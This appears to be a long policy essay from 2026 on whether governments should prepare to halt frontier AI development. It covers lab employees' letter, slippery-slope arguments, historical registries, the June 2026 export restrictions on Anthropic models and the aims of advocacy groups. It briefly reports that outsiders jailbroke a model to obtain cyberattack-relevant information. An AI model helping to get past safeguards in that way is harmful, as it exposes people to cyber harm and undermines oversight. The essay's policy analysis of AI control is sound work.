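Steven Sinofsky, the former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." He had a point about some of them, such as Amodei, who runs his company. But two labs might both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if they race, 9% if only one of them slows down and 4% if both do. A lab that slows down alone gives up its position to remove one percentage point of risk, while a joint slowdown removes six. Its staff could sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back also risk breaking antitrust law, as two of the signatories noted, which is a good reason to involve the government.

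Sinofsky's objection is stronger as a criticism of how the signatories used their positions. The AI Daily Brief complained that co-founders and chief scientists had published a list of names when they could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, partly agreed. He signed, but wrote that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Sinofsky's advice fits badly with Catalini's question, because American labs that just stopped would leave China to continue without competition from them.

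Critics again accused the leading labs of seeking regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of technology regulation, found it outrageous that the two leading labs wanted the government to seek limits on everyone, and warned of a "global AI gatekeeper". A start-up founder who posts as Suhail wanted officials to regulate the lab that releases an unsafe model and leave the rest of the industry alone. Sceptics in China also suspected that the leading labs wanted new rules because they were losing ground.

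A limit on the frontier alone would do little to protect the leading companies from competition because, like the thresholds in SB 1047, it would bind them first. They would gain if the rules also made newcomers ask for permission, which is presumably why Thierer chose the word "gatekeeper". The letter doesn't make clear which kind of rule its signatories wanted. But only days earlier, OpenAI had joined Meta, Microsoft and Google in signing Nvidia's open letter in favour of open-weight models. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had just reached the frontier. A company trying to keep rivals out would not have campaigned for such models.

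### Zuckerberg, Washington and Beijing

Mark Zuckerberg's attack on "doom" often appears as Meta's reply to the letter. He made it in several places, with varying wording. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July, he asked whether superintelligence would belong to a few institutions or to everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The Next Web credits the New York Times with his remark that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", and quotes him as saying that the rival labs' discourse is "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on the company's website, has the phrase "so filled with doom".

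The op-ed is unlikely to have been a reply to the letter, because both came out on the same day and the letter went online only that afternoon. The op-ed disputed the labs' general outlook. Zuckerberg's chief scientist signed the letter.

Zuckerberg's main worry, in a 6,500-word manifesto on 10 August, was that one government or company might get too much power over AI, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Halt preparedness raises the same worry because somebody has to control the halt. Some signatories shared it. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown or pause put control of AI into a few hands, and that he was signing because a mechanism invented in a crisis would be a bad one. The AI Daily Brief thought it naive to expect conscientious policymaking from Washington, and warned that the government doesn't give back power it is handed. Such a concentration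 of power would be a serious problem even if every signatory disliked the idea of a pause.

Before the letter, the Trump administration had argued that international AI governance would handicap the United States against China. In September, after Amodei had gone further than the letter and called for the industry to slow down, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Vice President JD Vance complained instead that the companies were "begging the government to regulate them", in the words of another TechRadar headline.

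Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, may have described the July request most exactly. Its article *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) explained that the signatories wanted a braking mechanism built in advance and were not asking for an immediate pause, contrasting this with the 2023 letter. Even so, its headline, roughly "More than 1,100 OpenAI and Anthropic employees jointly demand AI brakes", could be read as a demand to brake. The Fudan researchers had been less favorable to the June essay. They called it a "pause initiative" throughout, though they noted that Anthropic's proposal depended on others stopping too, and they doubted that any major state would slow down.

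Beijing's official criticism came in September, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", which he said would disrupt global AI governance. He was responding to an essay in which Amodei had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger. Guo was objecting to China being cast as the threat. His remark shows how hard it will be for a company that wants to beat China to win its cooperation, but not that China would refuse to discuss limits.

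### What the signatories wanted

In the first comment under the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to automate AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and concluded, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague David Clyde said he was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", and that it would be prudent to have the option.

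Others signed for nearly opposite reasons. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed" and possibly never necessary, but distinguished building the capacity for it from deciding to use it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be planned. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continued. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant shifting more research to safety without doing less overall. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what the phrase meant.

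Between six and ten of the 70 comments from the first day call for a slowdown now or soon, depending on how one reads remarks like "The world should take the time to do this right." None calls for American labs to stop alone. Wildeford's claim that the signatories don't want a pause is roughly right about most of those who commented, but too sweeping. The OpenAI researcher known as Roon, for example, said that if he had a magic button to slow AI capabilities worldwide, he would press it that day.

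A coalition like this is hard to accuse of hiding its aim. Gao published his under his own name at the top of the comments, and Song and Sawyer published their reluctance on the same page. A critic could still suspect the thousand or so people who signed without comment, and some of them may well want more than they said. But one would expect most people who sign a petition not to comment, and employees who signed anonymously have ordinary reasons for withholding their names.

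Ball's signature is the hardest to reconcile with a concealed campaign for a pause. He had predicted that SB 1047 would slowly kill open-source AI at the frontier, and as recently as June he had warned that Trump's testing order was preparing the way for licensing. In July he wrote that he didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. He compared it to preparing for a storm with a forecast 50% chance of arriving, and denied that this was a second pause campaign. If this were a cover story, he would have had to start building it by opposing bills that his supposed allies wanted.

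The signatories also included accelerationists, or at least people with accelerationist followers. One signatory at OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, told those followers, "I'm not in favor of stopping," and promised to fight any pause that threatened to last forever. In September the writer Venkatesh Rao went further in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), which used the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

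The letter gives the slippery-slope claim some support. The signatories asked Washington to build on its existing work to monitor new models, which is the kind of extension Ball had warned about in June. If the tools are built, people like Gao will press governments to use them. But other signatories would resist. Moore would want China to commit first, Song would ask for rigorous evidence and broad international consensus, and viemccoy has already promised a fight.

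## Can a registry or shutdown mandate lead step by step to a moratorium?

The claim that a registry or shutdown mandate would lead step by step to a moratorium is a prediction about what other people will do once either one exists. Critics usually assert it without explaining how it would come true. Defenders often dismiss it as a slippery slope, but that label doesn't refute it.

### When a slippery slope argument is sound

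In his 1985 article "Slippery Slopes", the legal scholar Frederick Schauer distinguished the "instant case", the decision to be made now, from the "danger case", the later decision that the critic fears. A slippery slope argument works only if deciding the instant case one way makes the danger case more likely in fact. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, applies this to tax. Congress's power to tax incomes would in theory let it charge 100%, but that doesn't create a slippery slope, because no government has a reason to wreck its own economy. Schauer thought that people often exaggerate slippery slope arguments and that whoever makes one should have to support it with evidence, but he didn't reject such arguments altogether.

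A government that can make a company register a training run may also be able to forbid the run, but it is a fallacy to conclude from this that it will. Defenders of registries make the opposite mistake when they dismiss the risk because filling in a form is nothing like a ban. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) accepted that people can often draw a clear line between two policies, but argued that what matters is whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw it there. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one you oppose. The two policies needn't resemble each other, and the change from one to the other can be sudden.

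Refusing a mandate can also start a slippery slope. Volokh notes that sometimes both available choices seem to lead somewhere bad. If Congress refuses to let anyone stop a dangerous model, and a model then kills people, the result may be a harsher law than the one Congress turned down.

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette warns in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that slippery slope arguments sound suggestive even when the details are vague or missing. The best protection is to ask who would act differently because of the first law, and how.

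### How one law could make the next more likely

Volokh's running example is gun registration leading to confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen and finds only two fairly plausible. Police can use a register to identify which homes to search, and it may also give them legal grounds to search. The six ways rank differently in plausibility for AI.

The most concrete way a registry or shutdown mandate could lead to a moratorium is by making one easier to enforce. Without a gun registry, confiscating guns would mean searching every home or relying on informers, and some voters who would like a ban would decide it wasn't worth the trouble. An AI registry would make a ban easier in the same way, but it would probably help a future government less than critics suppose. Only a handful of companies can spend $100 million on a training run, they are well known, and their data centres are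 hard to hide. A shutdown mandate for hosted models wouldn't add much either. Anthropic took two models offline within hours of the June order, though no law had required it to have a shutdown mechanism.

Verification would do much more to make a moratorium easier to adopt. Trump rejects calls to slow down because China might win, and that objection would be much weaker if inspectors could show that Chinese labs had really stopped. The slippery-slope claim therefore fits the tools requested in "Pacing the Frontier" better than it fits the kill switch bill, although those tools would restrain nobody at first.

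A registry can win votes for a moratorium without changing anyone's values, by making a moratorium easier to enforce. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 15 want no rules at all and 30 want a registry but would never support a moratorium. Another 30 want a moratorium in any case and vote for the registry as a start. The last 25 think a registry alone is useless paperwork, but they would support a moratorium that the government could enforce. The registry passes by 60 votes to 40. Before it existed, a moratorium would have had 30 votes, and now it has 55. The members who wanted only a registry have made possible the law they least wanted. They could have prevented this only by voting against a registry they thought was a good idea. Volokh calls this kind of loss the "slippery slope inefficiency".

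The 25 members in the example prefer either extreme to the middle, and Volokh calls such preferences multi-peaked. These preferences also explain what he calls enforcement-need slopes, which begin with a rule that doesn't work. Some voters would rather have no rule than one that companies flout, but once the rule exists, they would rather tighten it than repeal it. If a few start-ups trained large models without registering, Congress might respond by requiring chips that run only under licence.

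A law can also change attitudes. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people who see a rule in force may conclude that the reasons behind it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on them. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, likewise explains slippery slopes in law and policy as a progression of arguments, because one public action usually needs a justification that may then justify another. A registry that Congress adopts because AI might kill everyone therefore makes a moratorium easier to defend than a registry adopted to collect statistics would. But a rule can also reassure people. A voter who knows that every large model has a kill switch may see less need for a ban, which is close to Newsom's worry about a "false sense of security".

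Volokh's third route is tolerance of small changes. Voters and legislators have little time and tend to ignore changes that seem too small to fight over, and anyone who does fight them risks looking like a crank. Officials could lower a reporting threshold one year and add two weeks to a review the next. Such changes could slow AI development a good deal, but they are a less likely route to a moratorium, since everyone would notice the final step to a full halt.

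The fourth route changes who has political power. Volokh, in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, gives the example of letting noncitizen immigrants vote, which might lead to more benefits for noncitizens. Burdensome gun registration might discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer owners to oppose confiscation. An AI registry seems unlikely to have this effect. Filling in forms won't make companies poorer or persuade people to stop using their products, and the industry has plenty of money for campaigns. A new agency would bring in some inspectors and auditors with an interest in more rules, but they would be a small lobby compared with the companies they inspected.

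The last way one step could lead to another is through political momentum. A victory makes a movement look strong, which attracts donors and makes legislators less willing to oppose it. ControlAI, which welcomed the kill switch bill but wants much more, would surely use its passage to recruit. For this reason Volokh partly defends what he calls the ad hominem heuristic, a policy of opposing even minor proposals from groups that also want much broader ones, unless the proposal is clearly very good. This is a better argument than the one Jordan Schachtel made about the bill's endorsers, because it requires showing only that a win would make the Future of Life Institute more powerful, not that the institute was hiding anything.

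Legislators can reduce momentum by coupling proposals so that neither side looks like the clear winner, as Volokh suggests in *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*. Congress could, for example, pass a registry together with a federal override of state AI laws, which the industry wants. But the losing side may organise better after a defeat, so it is hard to predict which side will gain momentum.

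### A worked example with invented numbers

Each of these routes has several steps, and the chance of a moratorium depends on all of them. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose Congress passes a registry. There is a 70% chance that the registry survives and works. If it does, there is a 30% chance that a moratorium bill comes to a serious vote, and a 40% chance that the bill then passes. Multiplying the three gives an 8.4% chance of a moratorium within ten years.

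There is also a 30% chance that the registry fails. Congress could still pass a moratorium in that case, just as it could if it had never created a registry. Suppose that without a registry, the chance of a serious vote is 25% and the chance of passage is 20%, because a ban would be harder to enforce. Multiplying the resulting 5% by the 30% chance of failure adds 1.5 points, so the total chance of a moratorium after Congress passes the registry is 9.9%.

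The registry raises the chance of a moratorium from 5% to 9.9%, so only the increase of 4.9 percentage points counts against it. A critic who says that the registry brings a one-in-ten chance of a moratorium overstates its effect by about a factor of two. A defender who multiplies the steps and concludes that the whole chain is unlikely overlooks that the registry nearly doubles the risk.

The answer is sensitive to the guessed chance of a serious vote on a moratorium. A registry might lower that chance, because officials who know what a company is training can deal with that company alone. If it fell from 30% to 12.5%, the total chance of a moratorium would be 3.5% plus 1.5%, or 5%, the same as without a registry. If it fell further, the registry would make a moratorium less likely. The invented numbers can't be used to settle whether a registry would raise or lower the chance of a moratorium.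 Critics have to argue that preparation makes legislators keener on a moratorium or makes one easier to pass, and defenders have to argue that it gives legislators a better alternative.

Even if the registry does make a moratorium more likely, it may still be worth having. Someone who thinks a moratorium would be a disaster should still support the registry if its benefits outweigh about a twentieth of the harm they expect from a moratorium. Some of the 4.9-point increase would also come from moratoriums that Congress passed for good reasons after a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks a halt would be right in those circumstances should count them in the registry's favour.

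### What followed earlier monitoring schemes

The ozone treaties are the best historical case for the slippery-slope claim. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to study and monitor the ozone layer and share information about it, but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals suspected of damaging it. Two and a half years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a phase-out, which rich countries had to complete by 1996. Governments went from monitoring the problem to agreeing to ban the chemicals in about five years.

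The convention helped by giving governments a standing forum and a procedure for adding protocols. But two months after the signing, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which would have increased the pressure for limits with or without a treaty. Governments were also open about where they might be heading. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted limits in 1985 and accepted a weaker text because others refused. Chemical companies could also develop substitutes for CFCs and sell those instead. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, so its makers would have much more reason to resist a phase-out.

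Canada introduced a gun registry and later banned many firearms, but it abolished the registry eight years before the ban. Parliament passed a law in 1995 that required owners of rifles and shotguns to register them, and most had until 2003 to comply. The government had forecast a net cost of 2 million Canadian dollars, but in 2002 the auditor general reported that the programme would cost about a billion. The registry was resented in rural areas, which helped the Conservatives, who abolished it in 2012 and ordered its records destroyed. In May 2020, about two weeks after a gunman had killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, a Liberal government banned some 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms. In 2022 it froze sales of handguns.

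Critics could correctly point out that registration came before the bans. But the long-gun registry had been gone for eight years by 2020, so it can't have done much to make that year's ban easier to enforce. Some of the newly banned rifles had stayed on a separate register for more tightly controlled weapons, and that list was useful for those. Handguns had been registered since 1934, 88 years before Canada froze their sale, so if registration led to the freeze, it did so very slowly. The killings in Nova Scotia explain the timing of the 2020 ban much better. Politically, the long-gun registry probably did more to unite its opponents than to build momentum for bans.

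American greenhouse gas reporting shows that a registry doesn't have to lead to a limit on the activity it tracks. At the end of 2007 Congress funded a rule requiring large polluters to report their emissions, and thousands of plants have filed reports since 2010, but Congress has never capped national emissions. It did use the reports once, as the basis for a charge it created in 2022 on methane from oil and gas facilities. This was a small example of a cost-lowering slope, since the charge would have been harder to design without the data. In 2025 Congress postponed the charge to 2034, and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending the reporting requirement for most industries.

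Three cases are too few to show how often a registry leads to a ban, and a critic or a defender could pick different ones. They do suggest that the event people were reacting to mattered more than the registry. The Antarctic ozone hole and the Nova Scotia killings each had an obvious effect, while American emissions reports were collected for years with little effect.

### The restrictions of June 2026

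The June 2026 restrictions, which affected two companies, bear on the slope claim because they show what a government may do without any preparation.

On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on voluntary AI testing that opens by praising his administration for removing constraints on developers. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

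Officials then heard that outsiders had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had got past its safeguards. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that Amazon's researchers had used the model to get information useful for cyberattacks. Sacks said that the White House had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it and that Amodei had refused. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official also described asking the company to pause the release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter on 12 June, ten days after the president had signed an order that ruled out licensing. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model.

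The authority came from export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China. Lutnick cited two provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, which is a poor fit for a ban on every foreign national, including British and Canadian users. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

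It is doubtful that either provision covers typing a question into a chatbot. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it is a "release" of the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. The department had explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could have replied that access gives the technology away, because foreign labs can train their own models on a model's answers. Rozenshtein pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreign use of American technology over the internet, which suggests that its members didn't think the law already covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

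Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and said that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This equivalence claim is fairly good, because no company can make a model that nobody can jailbreak. The administration that set this standard had spent a year and a half opposing rules that might slow AI.

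Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June by allowing a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the remaining limits on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

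On 26 June, OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners that the administration had approved, about 20 according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). This time the government relied on a request, and its testing framework wasn't finished. OpenAI agreed but said this process shouldn't become the long-term default. After what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, the request must have been hard to refuse.

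These restrictions affected three models for a matter of weeks, and companies could go on training others, so they were not a moratorium. But they mean that the chance of a government stopping frontier AI without a registry or a shutdown mandate is not close to zero. The 5% baseline in the invented example may therefore be too low, and a higher baseline leaves less for a registry to add.

These events also provide some support for the slope claim. Ball warned in early June that the testing order would prepare the way for licensing. By late July the White House was close to finishing a framework for reviewing models, and *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about whether it would really be voluntary. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the government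 still hadn't published the framework. If that description is right, a scheme that disclaimed licensing became something like it in about four months. It is less clear that the June order caused this. Lutnick used a different law, and officials had been worried about hacking since Anthropic described in the spring what Mythos could do. Without the order, they might have sent more letters like the one to Anthropic.

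The episode frightened allies more than it frightened American accelerationists. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, as saying that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" and was more than willing to use it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member, said that Europe couldn't keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Asian technology executives used the interruption to advertise their own products. Rubio's cable of 16 July told American diplomats to answer that a 30-day testing window was not a kill switch and that the government had no "magic button". The government did lack such a button, since Lutnick had to write a letter. But Anthropic had switched off both models by midnight, so the distinction probably didn't reassure European customers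 much.

Politico reported that Lieu cited the clampdowns on both companies when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In that respect, a crude shutdown led to a proposed shutdown mandate, while critics of preparedness usually predict the reverse.

### Could a short pause become permanent?

If a registry or a mandate did lead to a pause, much of the objection would depend on how long the pause lasted. In a 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI might be dangerous, listed ways a pause could go wrong. In one of them, governments present a pause as a short break so that safety research and society can catch up, but it becomes a permanent ban and humanity never gets the benefits of superintelligence. This could happen without anyone deciding on a permanent ban, because officials may just keep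 extending the pause.

Some temporary halts have ended, and others have lasted. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met in California in February 1975, and the American government issued safety guidelines in 1976, after which the work resumed. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and promised to reconsider by 1990. The suspension is still in force more than 40 years after the vote, though Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed whaling in its own waters. The biologists had a specific question they could answer, and most of them wanted to go back to work. Many of the governments that voted against whaling had come to oppose it on principle, so evidence that some whale populations had recovered didn't change their minds.

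A pause on frontier AI could resemble either case. The companies would want to go back to work. But the usual condition for restarting is that people can be sure of controlling the technology, which is much vaguer than the condition the biologists faced, and a regulator who allowed a disaster would get far more blame than one who delayed a cure. Supporters of a pause reply that no realistic worldwide pause would have a fixed length. It would end when governments agreed that it was safe to continue, or agreed to take the risk. In saying so, they concede much of Bostrom's point, because one powerful government could then keep the pause going by withholding its agreement.

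Bostrom also worries that a pause might come too early. If nothing bad happened, people would conclude that it had been pointless and would be less willing to pause when it mattered. This is an argument against pausing now. If anything, it favours preparation, since a government that is ready to halt AI development can wait longer before doing so. His fear that enforcement would need a totalitarian apparatus is harder to answer. Supporters reply that the world controls nuclear material without global tyranny. That comparison works as long as frontier training needs enormous data centres, but less well once it doesn't.

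The economist Robin Hanson's case against pause rules starts with falling costs. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. That is the cost of running models, and the cost of training one to a given standard may fall more slowly. But even if it fell only threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years and about $400,000 in five. A rule meant to keep that level of ability out of private hands would at first cover a few companies in two countries, and later universities and small firms almost everywhere. Hanson adds that no clear boundary separates AI from other software, and that agencies tend to widen their own scope even when technology doesn't change. He thinks the rules would eventually need something like a world government, and that "pause" is a misleading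 name because nobody is close to a breakthrough in controlling AI.

One reply is to regulate only the most advanced models of the day, so that the threshold rises as the technology spreads. Hanson accepts that this might work if weaker AIs are harmless while stronger ones exist to restrain them. But he argues that if the rules held back the frontier, more and more developers would catch up with it and become subject to the rules. This is a good argument against a long freeze, but a much weaker one against a registry with a rising threshold or against H.R. 9917, which can stop a large company's model only after an incident.

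Hanson's other objection is that people mostly learn to control things by watching them misbehave, so a ban on powerful AI would also stop people from learning to control it. One reply is that much of the danger comes from haste. Companies in a race make careless mistakes they already know how to avoid, and a slower schedule would help prevent those even if nobody had a new idea about control. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify a clumsy remedy, so the dispute is partly over how bad the problem is.

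Supporters of preparedness answer both men by comparing a prepared government with an unprepared one. The same comparison underlies "radical optionality", a proposal for governments to keep their choices open by building up their abilities in advance. After a catastrophe, governments will act whether or not they have suitable tools. The June order, which came with no published standard for imposing or lifting the restriction, shows what acting without them may look like. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said he found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't share. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, which software lacks.

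But governments find crude tools hard to keep using, an advantage that supporters of preparedness tend to overlook. The ban on Fable and Mythos angered allies, rested on doubtful law and hurt American customers, and it was over in 18 days. A careful statute with clear triggers and settled procedures would produce fewer mistakes, and orders under it would be easier to defend in court and to leave in place. Preparation could therefore make halts rarer and narrower but longer. Someone who mainly fears a permanent ban might reasonably prefer the crude tools.

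Expiry dates would reduce that worry. Volokh, in *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, argues that firm constitutional limits can make a modest regulation easier to accept, because people who fear the next step know that courts would block it. An ordinary statute is a weaker guarantee, since a later Congress can repeal its limits. Even so, if an order lapsed after 30 days unless Congress voted to renew it, those who wanted a longer halt would have to win a vote each time. The whaling commission had promised only to reconsider its suspension, so the suspension continued when members couldn't agree. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require even reconsideration, and an order under it has no end date.

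## What do advocates of halt preparedness say they finally want?

The accusation of a hidden aim is true only of people who want a pause and conceal it. Most of the campaign groups behind halt preparedness want frontier AI stopped, or at least superintelligence banned, but they say so in their headlines and fundraising appeals. Most other advocates publicly oppose a pause or say they don't know whether the world will ever need one. What evidence there is of concealment mainly concerns people at AI companies, and it comes largely from campaigners who want those people to speak up.

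### Groups that want a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025) set out MIRI's plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May. They compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: light regulation, a US government project to build it first, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and an off switch that leads to a halt. They favour the off switch because they want the halt, and they think the other three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. By a halt they mean a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that it can safely resume, which might take decades of research.

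The agenda's table of contents lists an off switch, emergency measures, a short-term pause and a long-term moratorium, in that order, which matches a critic's warning that an off switch would lead to a short pause and then a long moratorium. This supports the slope claim, at least as a guide to what MIRI will push for once a switch exists, but it contradicts the hidden-aim claim because the sequence is published.

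Barnett and Scher also appeal to readers who doubt that AI will escape human control, arguing that the power to monitor and restrict AI development would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability too. Someone could support an off switch for those reasons and later find that they had helped MIRI get its halt, but the same paragraph begins by explaining that MIRI wants the switch because it wants the halt. The agenda also acknowledges that the plan is difficult to implement, incomplete and slow to deliver the benefits of AI, and it rates the risk of locking in a bad political order as medium.

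MIRI wants to stop the most capable general AI systems and leave other uses of AI alone. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canadian MPs that "branding is hard" and that building an off switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The word "all" was accurate, and an MP who listened to the whole answer would have known what MIRI wanted, because he also said that countries need to be able to agree to stop pushing the frontier, that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and that MIRI had sketched an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until people can create it safely.

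The campaign group PauseAI (2024) is barely an advocate of preparedness, because it wants governments to pause now and wants monitoring tools to enforce the pause. Its proposal would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, until developers can guarantee their safety and keep them under democratic control. Among other tests, a system would count as more powerful if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Meta's largest model of 2024, which anyone could download, had already used nearly 4 × 10^25. PauseAI adds that nobody should ever train systems this powerful unless someone learns to control them.

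The same page has a short list of "other measures that effectively slow down" AI. PauseAI would ban training on copyrighted material, partly to settle the copyright problem and partly because a ban would delay superintelligence. It would also make developers liable for crimes their models commit. This is the nearest any of these groups comes to what critics suspect, which is supporting a rule with an ordinary justification because it would also slow AI down. A novelist campaigning for the copyright rule may have no opinion on superintelligence, but can easily find out that PauseAI has a second motive, because it gives both reasons in the same sentence.

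PauseAI also accepts much of Robin Hanson's objection that pause rules would have to spread as AI gets cheaper. It expects that training a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost only a few thousand dollars, so it suggests considering limits on chip improvements and on publishing new training methods, with the publishing limits enforced like bans on illegal pornography.

ControlAI is the most important case, because it supported both the AI Kill Switch Act and Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that the group's mission requires an international prohibition on superintelligence. They admit that this would at a minimum mean "significantly slowing down improvements in general-purpose AI" and giving up economic and military advantages. They put the chance of success at about 10% with $50 million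 a year and about 30% with $500 million.

ControlAI tells lawmakers the same thing. It reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff on the risk of extinction and the need for a global ban. Its *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, and Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words". ControlAI does work by steps, as critics of preparedness fear, and it publishes its method. When a goal is too distant, it picks the most ambitious intermediate goal it can act on and measure. But several of the steps it measures are public statements, such as British lawmakers mentioning extinction or superintelligence after a briefing, so each success makes the final aim better known.

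Connor Leahy, whom Congressman Ted Lieu's office identified in July as ControlAI's US executive director, called for further work on superintelligence when he endorsed the kill switch bill, but he did not say that this meant a worldwide ban. Still, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March, so the omission can't have misled many people in Congress.

ControlAI opposes some measures that would slow AI, such as the data centre moratoriums that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez support, because it only supports measures that deal with extinction risk. Its support for the Kill Switch Act therefore implies that it thinks the Act helps with that risk. The Act wouldn't stop anyone from training a superintelligence that had not yet misbehaved, so ControlAI probably values it partly as a step towards something stronger.

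ControlAI has called for both limits on AI development and preparations for a shutdown for years. Its page *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, which seems to date from 2023, first asks for a cap on computing power that would halt "only the most risky" AI work. It then asks for a kill switch, with versions for companies, governments and the whole world, and for drills in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months.

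The Future of Life Institute is just as open about its aim. Its October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety called this a moratorium, which is fair, since the ban has conditions for lifting it. The institute also put its aim in its headlines, announcing the statement as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* and later running *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* in its newsletter.

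In March 2026, four months before the Kill Switch Act, the institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence and, directly below that, for off switches on powerful AI systems. Hamza Chaudhry's endorsement of the Act selectively left out the ban, but the institute had already published the two demands together.

A ban on superintelligence is narrower than the pause on giant AI experiments that the institute wanted in 2023, because companies could keep training better models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. The size of the difference depends on how close the most advanced models are to superintelligence, which nobody can measure well. ControlAI admits that its own proposed ban would significantly slow general-purpose AI, which suggests that the difference could be small in practice.

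The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, wants a pause sooner than almost anyone else. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote on 1 December that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. He wrote that the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

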